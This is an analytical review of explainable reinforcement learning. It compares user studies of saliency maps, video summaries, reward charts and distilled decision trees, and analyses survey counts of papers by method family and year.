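Towers showed 26 student volunteers five kinds of explanation for agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Two were saliency maps, one made with Grad-CAM and the other by blurring regions of the screen. The other three were videos of the agent's past play, which suggest what it may do next:

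- **Similar situations:** a program searches 60,000 recorded moments for those most like the present one and shows two five-second clips of what followed.
- **Similar skills:** a program divides past play into "skills", meaning repeated sequences of actions with a common goal, and shows an example of the skill that the agent seems to be using.
- **Labelled skills:** the same kind of video comes with a written description of the skill.

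The students rated how well they understood each explanation, whether it was detailed enough, how satisfying it was, and whether it let them predict the next action. On a scale from 1 to 5, labelled skills averaged 4.0, similar situations 3.5 and similar skills 3.3. Both kinds of saliency map averaged 2.5.

In direct comparisons with the maps, the students preferred similar situations 63% of the time, similar skills 87% and labelled skills 100%. The three average 83.3%, although the thesis introduction gives 80.7%. All the percentages for individual pairs are rounded multiples of one sixth, such as 17%, 50% and 83%. Twenty-six people answering each question once could not produce these figures, so some may be based on as few as six answers.

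The students also preferred the skill videos to the maps even though the skills were poorly defined. Towers measured how closely sequences of actions matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Breakout, examples of one skill matched examples of a different skill (0.64) better than they matched each other (0.60). Some skills lasted a single action and others several hundred. Towers concludes that the study can only show which explanations people liked, because no question had a right answer that could test whether the explanations worked.

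### Guessing an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used questions with right answers. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so its goal was to lose a life quickly.

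They recruited 100 people online. Participants saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose the agent's goal from the four options. Each person answered four questions with each of four explanations:

- videos of similar situations, as in the first study
- a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps, with a summary written by a language model
- a sentence naming the agent's next action
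- a saliency map made with SARFA, which highlights what is specific to the chosen action.

The middle columns of the table show the number of correct answers out of about 100 for each goal. Guessing would give about 25.

| Explanation | Eat dots | Eat pills and ghosts | Stay alive | Lose a life | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situations | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 | 53.0% |
| Expected rewards | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 | 34.9% |
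| Next action | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 28.7% |
| SARFA | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 22.5% |

With 400 answers per explanation, guessing would usually score between about 21% and 29%. The results for the next action and SARFA both fall within that range. The score for expected rewards is above it mainly because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign. On the other three goals combined, people who saw expected rewards were right about 30% of the time.

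Only with the videos did people identify all four goals clearly better than by guessing. They still confused goals that led to similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 answers named pills and ghosts, and 41 named dots.

Towers developed both of the explanations that ranked highest, and the task suited them because a video can show an agent pursuing its goal, whereas SARFA explains a single move. One participant found the goal "much harder to discern without movement or the wider context" when looking at a heat map. The study also had no group that watched randomly chosen clips of the agent, so it cannot show whether finding similar situations helps more than just watching the agent play.

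In Puri and colleagues' study, SARFA's maps did help chess players, who only had to find one good move. The two results are compatible, because knowing which pieces matter to a move is different from knowing what an agent is trying to achieve over a whole game.

### Confidence and accuracy

Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study also reported how confident they were in each answer and how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. In the next table, "confident" includes "very confident".

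| Explanation | Overall accuracy | Share of answers given confidently | Accuracy of confident answers | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar situations | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the agent's goal almost as well from its next action as from the videos, but they were right only about half as often with the next action. They rated expected rewards lowest for understanding, although this explanation came second in accuracy. Several found the chart hard to interpret, and the written summary that Towers had added for people without technical knowledge did not solve the problem.

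Across all four explanations, a person's average confidence correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Towers and colleagues conclude that self-reported ratings cannot establish whether an explanation is effective. An engineer who relied on such ratings could choose an explanation that makes people confident in wrong answers.

The correlation might be stronger among people who paid closer attention. The survey had no attention checks after the opening instructions, and the average time per question fell from over 30 seconds to around 15. Most people spent three to six minutes on the questions, and almost everyone who spent more than eight minutes scored above 35%. Four questions per explanation is also too few to measure one person's accuracy precisely.

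### Saliency maps and reward charts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits an agent's expected reward into types. Four groups, totaling 124 non-experts, studied an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars for each type of reward, one saw both and one saw neither. The researchers then scored each person's *mental model*, their understanding of how the agent works.

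Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. This fits the idea that the two are complementary, since a map shows which objects influence the agent and the bars show its expected gains and losses. Either one might still help by itself, because a study with about 31 people per group could easily have missed a small benefit. The result also does not show that both together are better than one, because that would require a significant difference between the group with both and the groups with only one.

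*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), by Septon and colleagues, added reward decomposition charts to HIGHLIGHTS summaries, which show important moments from an agent's play. The charts substantially improved people's understanding. An earlier study that added saliency maps to the same kind of summary found little benefit.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the charts did better partly because they come from values the agent learns and uses, while a saliency map is made afterwards and may not be faithful to the agent. They also acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited their task too well. People asked what an agent values can almost read the answer from a chart of its expected rewards.

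*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), by Amitai, Septon and Amir, introduces an explanation based on the outcomes of alternative actions. It compares this method with reward decomposition, chosen partly because saliency maps had been less helpful in earlier work. Amitai and colleagues argue that the two methods complement each other, because both show trade-offs between actions but give different information about them.

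### Different tests of understanding

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation as well as asking what they think of it. The warehouse cart shows how far apart the possible tests are:

| What the study measures | Question about the cart |
|---|---|
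| Preference | Which of these two explanations do you like better? |
| Satisfaction | Is this explanation good enough for you? |
| Predicting the next action | Will the cart charge or go to the shelf? |
| Identifying the goal | What is the cart trying to achieve? |
| Answering "what if?" | What would have to change for the cart to go to the shelf? |
| Finding a fault | Is the cart doing anything wrong, and why? |

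A person who can predict an agent's actions may still not notice when some of them become unnecessary. Suppose engineers fit a bigger battery to a cart that decides when to charge itself. A worker who knows the cart's rule can still predict every action, but the rule doesn't show that some of the charging is no longer needed. A worker who knows that the cart charges because it predicts its battery would otherwise run flat has a reason to check whether that prediction still holds.

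People can be less satisfied with explanations that help them understand an agent better. In the study by Huber and colleagues, altered game screens helped people work out what different Pacman agents valued, but people who saw no altered screens were significantly more satisfied than one of the two groups that did. Huber and colleagues suggest that the pictures' poor visual quality may be the reason.

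It is easy to test whether people can predict an agent's next action in any environment with a short list of actions. According to Gyevnar and Towers, the weakness of this test is that people may be right by guessing. An agent may also take thousands of actions to reach a goal, and understanding each one separately may not reveal the overall plan. Testing whether people can identify the goal addresses this, but researchers must train a separate agent for each possible goal. Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking about sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge, although nobody has an objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal.

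No single test can rank all the families of explanation, because a test is pointless for any explanation that contains the answer. For example, a description of the agent's next action cannot be tested fairly by having people predict that action. The same is true of counterfactual explanations and "what if?" questions.

Gyevnar and Towers offer these questions as ways to measure knowledge that would help with debugging, but none is directly about whether an agent is faulty. Earlier experiments were closer to the real task. Greydanus and colleagues asked students to recognise an agent that relied on planted hints, and Olson and colleagues asked people to identify an agent that could not see its own ship. The explanations helped in both studies, but each study tested only one family of explanation.

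Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policies of two simulated robots by showing them the robots' behaviour. People remembered the policies better over time if they also corrected mistaken examples and explained their reasoning. Those who inferred a robot's rewards from its behaviour were best at predicting its actions. This suggests that understanding an agent's goals can help people predict what it will do, although people who are good at such tasks may simply be more likely to reason that way.

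### Should people be the judges?

Xiong and colleagues warn that relying too much on human judgement can reward explanations for being persuasive, because people tend to favour simple ones. They call their own tests "objective" because these measure fidelity and stability without involving people. Gyevnar and Towers instead use "objective" for tests of what people do, such as how many goals they identify correctly. The two kinds of test measure different things, so a saliency map might accurately show what an agent uses and still lead viewers to the wrong goal, while a misleading explanation might help them guess correctly.

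Xiong and colleagues' warning applies most directly to ratings. Testing people with questions that have known answers gives less credit to merely persuasive explanations, as the Ms. Pac-Man study showed. But the choice of comparison groups also matters. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that sees no explanation, to show how much people can work out by themselves. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Alabdulkarim and Riedl, includes a group that sees only the correct answers to the prediction questions. Comparing this group with the others helps to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of learning the answers.

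### The missing comparison with decision trees

None of the comparisons described above includes a distilled decision tree. Saulières also cites a comparison by Pierson and colleagues (2024), which covers behaviour summaries, saliency maps and graphs. Silva and colleagues tested small trees on people, but those trees were not distilled from an agent, and the study included neither saliency maps nor expected outcomes.

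A fair comparison would be hard to design. Gyevnar and Towers consider readable policies such as trees well suited to "what if?" questions, since a person can change a feature and follow the branches again. A small tree would also make it easy to predict the next action, because it gives the action for every state. Doing well on either task would not show that the person understood the agent's goal. People could also follow the tree perfectly and still be wrong about the agent if the tree were a poor copy of it.

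The result would also depend on the tree's size and the features it used. In Ms. Pac-Man, a tree would be readable only if it used features such as the distance to the nearest ghost, while a saliency map would show the original screen. The study would then compare two descriptions of the game as well as two kinds of explanation.

### How many papers test their methods on people?

Of the 238 papers that Saulières places directly within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 (23%) included a user study of their method. Towers and colleagues report a similar share, 16 of 74 papers, for a later version of the survey by Milani and colleagues. Saulières also considers the lack of a unified way to compare methods a shortcoming of the field.

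Saulières argues that every method should have at least one user study, because people use the explanations. This is reasonable for a heat map meant to help an operator, but less so for trees that a computer is meant to check, such as those of Bastani and colleagues.

Some user studies also find little benefit from an explanation. The object maps that Iyer and colleagues tested, for example, hardly improved people's predictions of the next move. Other studies ask participants only for ratings, which did not reliably track accuracy in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues. Therefore, probably fewer than 55 papers have evidence that an explanation helps people do something.

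The number of papers on a family therefore measures research activity rather than usefulness. Saulières lists more papers on feature importance than on expected outcomes, but explanations about the future did better in the Ms. Pac-Man study, and reward charts added more to behaviour summaries than saliency maps did. These few studies cannot show that expected outcomes are more useful in general, because their tasks favoured explanations about goals and rewards. The number of papers on distillation is even harder to interpret, because none of these comparisons shows whether people learn more from a distilled tree than from the other two kinds of explanation.

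## Why feature importance leads, and whether tree distillation is growing

User studies do not explain why feature importance has more papers than expected outcomes or distillation, because saliency maps, its largest branch, had mixed results in them. Four other explanations are plausible. Researchers could take tools ready-made from image classification, the methods are cheap to run, they work on an agent without retraining it, and Atari games give everybody the same test. Each explanation implies that certain kinds of paper should be common, and the tables in Saulières's survey are detailed enough to check. They contain 55 entries for feature importance, 30 different works on expected outcomes and 35 distilled policies of all kinds. (Each figure differs by one from the total the survey prints.)

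### Tools from image classification

Saulières offers an explanation close to the first. Few papers explain sequences of actions, and Saulières assumes this is because research on classifiers influenced the field. Most classifier methods explain either one decision or the whole model. Rachum and colleagues found the same shortage when they pooled three surveys, one of them by Saulières. Of 328 papers, 11 explained a trajectory, 105 a single action and 192 a whole policy.

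The conjecture is about sequences, but it extends naturally to feature importance, because classifier tools could score inputs but not explain expected outcomes.

The dates are consistent with three tools having helped feature importance take the lead: LIME, which appeared in 2016, and SHAP and Grad-CAM, which appeared in 2017. Twenty of the 55 feature importance entries use one of these tools, and all 20 date from 2019 or later. Ten feature importance papers appeared in 2019, compared with six in all the years before, and five of the ten used one of the three tools.

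*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this emphasis to an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Many early advances dealt with systems that make a single decision, such as neural network classifiers. Bekkemoen dates the programme's launch to May 2017, shortly before the number of papers on explaining agents began to rise.

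But research on classifiers also supplied tools for distillation. CART, the standard program for building trees, dates from 1984. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which distills agents into trees, cites work by Hinton and others from 2015 to 2017 for the general idea of distilling a network. Ready-made tools can therefore help explain why there are more papers on feature importance than on expected outcomes, but not why there are more than on distillation.

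### Low cost

If low computing cost drew researchers to feature importance, the cheapest methods should be the most common. They are not:

| Kind of method | Entries | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 15 | Usually a change to the network, and training |
| SHAP | 13 | Many runs of the agent, or fewer with DeepSHAP |
| Perturbation | 10 | Often hundreds of runs per image |
| Gradient | 7 | One pass forwards and one backwards |
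| Counterfactual states | 5 | In three cases, training an image generator |
| LIME | 3 | Many runs of the agent |
| Other | 2 | Varies |

Gradient methods need the least computation but have fewer than half as many entries as attention. Five of the SHAP papers use Kernel SHAP and five use the faster DeepSHAP, so speed does not seem to explain that choice either.

Researchers' time may matter more than computing time. Installing SHAP takes less work than designing a new kind of agent, even if SHAP then takes several seconds to compute each explanation. The effort a method requires would then be part of the first reason rather than a separate one.

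### No retraining

Some feature importance methods work on any trained agent of the right type. Saulières notes, for example, that Grad-CAM works on a convolutional network without changing it or training it further. This is an advantage over reward decomposition, which requires the designer to split the reward before training. Reward decomposition accounts for 8 of the 30 works on expected outcomes.

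However, most of the 15 attention methods, the largest group of feature importance methods, lack this advantage because they add a block near the start of the network and the agent has to learn with it in place. This suggests that avoiding retraining is not the main reason researchers use feature importance.

Attention may appeal to researchers for a different reason, which is that it can help an agent learn as well as explain its choice of action. Saulières describes a module by Liu and colleagues (2022) that does both by indicating the regions of the image to focus on. Bekkemoen suggests that methods built into the agent are less common overall because they may harm its performance. A module that improves performance avoids that problem and also gives researchers a heat map.

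Bekkemoen's figures give some support to the retraining argument as an explanation for why feature importance leads expected outcomes. More than half of the studies on expected outcomes build the explanation into the agent, compared with about two fifths of those on feature importance. The argument cannot explain the lead over distillation, because distillation never requires changing the agent.

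### Shared tests on Atari games

Because most experiments on saliency maps use Atari games, researchers can compare a new map with older ones on the same screens.

Feature importance leads only because of saliency maps. Without them, it would have 23 entries, fewer than expected outcomes (30) or distillation (35). Research on saliency maps does not depend on Atari games. Of the first eleven studies in Bekkemoen's list of built-in feature importance methods, four used Atari games and five used driving data or driving games. The other two families also use Atari games. VIPER's best-known tree plays Pong, and Towers and colleagues tested their lists of expected rewards on Breakout and Space Invaders.

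The agents in these papers all see images, which put the other two families of methods at a disadvantage. A readable tree needs a list of objects instead of pixels, and reward decomposition needs several types of reward, whereas an Atari game normally supplies only a score. Saliency maps need neither, and they can use existing tools from image classification. These two advantages probably best explain why feature importance leads, although nobody has asked researchers why they chose their methods.

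### Scores leave out what an action is for

The main objection to feature importance comes from the same history. Baier and colleagues accept that a method borrowed from explaining single decisions can reveal which features influenced an agent's action. But it does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. The warehouse cart's Shapley values show that the low battery and the distant shelf both favoured charging, but they contain no information about deliveries.

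Researchers in automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions from a model of the task, had dealt with this problem long before. Baier and colleagues cite work from 1992 that justified individual actions by their role in making a plan valid. They argue that every explanation method they discuss could in principle be used outside its own subfield, but that few people look across all the subfields. For example, model reconciliation, which corrects a person's mistaken picture of the task or the robot, is well established in planning, but very few researchers have tried it in reinforcement learning.

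The objection is strongest when the scores explain the choice of action. Some newer methods instead score how much each input affects something in the future, such as the reward expected at a particular step or the agent's actual performance. But their explanations are still lists of inputs, so a person has to guess what the agent expects to happen.

Bekkemoen concludes that neither feature importance nor distilled agents can answer "why" questions about long-term consequences, and recommends reward decomposition or belief maps for those questions. Growth in tree distillation would therefore not address the objection by Baier and colleagues.

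### Counting papers by year

Counting the dated entries in Saulières's tables shows when each family was active:

| Year | Feature importance | Expected outcomes | Distilled trees | All distilled policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2018 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 2019 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2021 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2022 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2023 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
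| Total | 55 | 30 | 17 | 35 |

The last column includes works on decision trees. Each work counts once per family, under the year Saulières gives for it, which may be later than the year it first appeared. For example, the saliency method of Greydanus and colleagues came out in 2017 but counts under 2018. Two works that Saulières lists twice under expected outcomes count once here. Three works, including Carbone's thesis, belong to two families, so they count in both.

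Papers that distilled into decision trees became more common in 2020 and then stayed at four or five a year through 2022. Distillation as a whole fell slightly, from eight papers in 2019 to six in 2022. Trees accounted for one of the eight and four of the six. In this sample, the share of trees grew mainly because researchers published fewer distilled programs and graphs.

Bekkemoen's yearly figures show much faster growth:

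| Year | Feature importance | Agent distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | – |
| 2018 | 4 | 3 |
| 2019 | 8 | 3 |
| 2020 | 7 | 7 |
| 2021 | 12 | 15 |
| 2022, to mid-year | 8 | 6 |

Bekkemoen calls feature importance the most researched family and distillation a trend, and the paper counts in Bekkemoen's table support both descriptions. Distillation grew fivefold between 2019 and 2021 and overtook feature importance in 2021. Its share of the two families' combined papers rose from 27% to 56% over the same period. The first half of 2022 is too short to show whether this growth continued. The table's distillation row has one blank year, assumed here to be 2017.

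Bekkemoen lists 15 distillation papers for 2021 and Saulières lists 6. Part of the difference is that Bekkemoen includes some causal graphs and other models that Saulières puts in other categories. Saulières also relies on earlier surveys, which probably adds to the difference because it favours papers that other people have already noticed. Bekkemoen's systematic search is therefore the better evidence for growth up to 2021. But its figures cover every kind of distilled model, so they do not show how much of the growth came from trees.

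### The missing trees of 2023 and 2024

The zeros in the last two years do not mean that researchers stopped distilling agents into trees. Saulières started from 12 surveys, but seven were published in 2023 or earlier, so they could contribute little recent work. The survey includes one 2024 tree method, by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, but Saulières classifies it under programs because it converts the trees into Python. The survey also omits at least one relevant 2024 paper, cited in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, in which Green and Sheppard add pruning to a tree with formulas in its leaves.

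Expected outcomes had their best year in 2023, with seven papers, when distilled trees had none. One of the seven is by Saulières, who may know recent work on that subject better than work on the others. With numbers this small, a few overlooked papers could change the results for any of the families.

### Recent examples

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv for "distilling deep reinforcement learning policy into decision tree", one from January 2025 onwards and one from January 2026 onwards, turned up eight papers that distill agents into trees. In 2025 there were four:

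- *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) copies existing neural network agents into 15 kinds of simpler policy, including ordinary and oblique trees, to compare them.
- *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses DAgger to fit a tree to an agent, then extracts a description of the agent's behaviour from the tree for a language model to explain.
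- *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) distills a heating controller into trees with 3, 7, 15 or 31 decision nodes. Trees that grow only where they need more detail came closer to the original's reward than full trees of the same size, provided they had enough nodes.
- *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fits both trees and linear formulas to agents that play Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. One of the formulas adds up eight weighted features, with weights as small as 0.0000129, which shows why a reader might prefer a tree.

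The other four date from 2026:

- *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits one tree to each member of a team of agents, using 100,000 recorded decisions and 50 features.
- *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) copies a balancing controller into a tree that asks at most seven questions. The main test is whether the tree can keep its balance for 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, rather than how closely it matches the original.
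- *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distills a network into a large tree and removes branches step by step, measuring the reward after each step. A user can then see how much performance each simplification costs.
- *ReShap* includes distilled trees for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, Road Runner and Lunar Lander.

Two of the trees in *ReShap* are single leaves with no questions. One represents a Ms. Pac-Man agent that chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, and the other represents a Road Runner agent that did so in all 278,159. Both trees match the recordings perfectly. They are also useful as warnings, because an engineer can see at once that the agent is not reacting to the game.

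These papers are examples rather than a full count. Each search kept only the six to eight best matches, so we can't infer the trend from the equal numbers for 2025 and 2026. Neither search covered 2023 or 2024. The papers do show that work on distilled trees continued after the period in which Saulières lists none.

The 2025 search also found a paper that argues against tree distillation, *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025). It repeats the objection that imitation wastes the few splits a small tree has, and instead searches directly for a small tree that performs well.

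### Growing with the field, or faster?

Even a reliable rise in the number of tree papers would mean little if the whole field were growing at the same rate. Towers charts the papers published each year from 2010 to 2024 that mention "explainable artificial intelligence" or "explainable reinforcement learning", and describes the recent increase as exponential. Most of those papers presumably have nothing to do with reinforcement learning, so the chart shows the growth of explainable AI in general rather than that of explainable reinforcement learning.

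Tree distillation's share of research on explaining agents grows only if its papers increase faster than the field's total. Measuring this would require running the same search for every year and dividing the number of tree papers by that total. Bekkemoen's figures allow a rough version of this comparison up to 2021, when distillation was gaining on feature importance. There are no equivalent figures for later years.

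Researchers in the area see decision trees as increasingly popular. Rieder and colleagues write that trees have recently become customary for representing controllers and policies, and they cite case studies and software tools. Their view is informed, but it covers trees computed directly from a model of the task as well as trees distilled from a trained agent.

### Why distill an agent into a tree?

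Formal verification is the best-supported reason researchers give for distilling policies into trees. It was the original purpose of VIPER, and Bastani and colleagues used it to find and fix a fault in a Pong player. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* extends the idea to teams of agents. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* argues that people hesitate to deploy neural network policies because nobody can guarantee their stability or robustness. Its claim that proving properties of a network is impossible is too strong, because Bastani and colleagues did so for one network, though much more slowly than for a tree.

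Verification does not require a tree that people can read. The trees for the team of agents each have about 1,800 internal nodes at a maximum depth of 15, and about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20. Instead of showing a whole tree, the paper reports that 18% of the splits test the distance to the nearest target, 12% the number of communication links and 9% the distance to the boundary. This is close to a feature importance score. If verification is driving the growth, many of the new trees may do little to help people understand agents.

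Language models may make larger trees more useful. *ReShap* includes a prompt for having a language model explain a decision by tracing its path through the tree, so the reader doesn't have to look at the other branches. But the explanation comes from the tree and not directly from the agent, so either the tree or the language model could introduce an error.

Editing by hand is a more demanding goal. An engineer who adds a question to a tree, as in the Pong repair, or changes a line of the Python code that Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues produce, has to understand how the change will affect the rest of the policy. This gets harder as the tree grows. The pruning method may help, because it lets an engineer choose a smaller tree and see what is lost. An edited tree is no longer an accurate copy of the agent, so editing is only a reason to distill the agent if the tree will replace it.

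Cheap hardware is another good reason to distill an agent, though it has nothing to do with explaining one. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* points out that small microcontrollers may be unable to run a deep network, particularly when they have to react quickly. The balancing controller's network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, with 65,536 weights between them, while the tree makes a decision with at most seven comparisons. The hardware argument also applies to other simple models, including the linear formulas that *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization* uses.

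Regulation is the weakest of the four reasons. Rachum and colleagues list it among the motives for the field as a whole, and Towers discusses the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, and US rules on credit scores. The European provision that Towers quotes concerns fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing an online credit application. Few of the agents in these papers make decisions of that kind, and Towers says such laws are likely to be extended to reinforcement learning in the future. Stricter laws would not necessarily favour trees, either. Towers reports that some researchers consider SHAP the only explanation method that complies with the law, because of its mathematical guarantees. If regulators agreed, stricter laws would favour feature importance.
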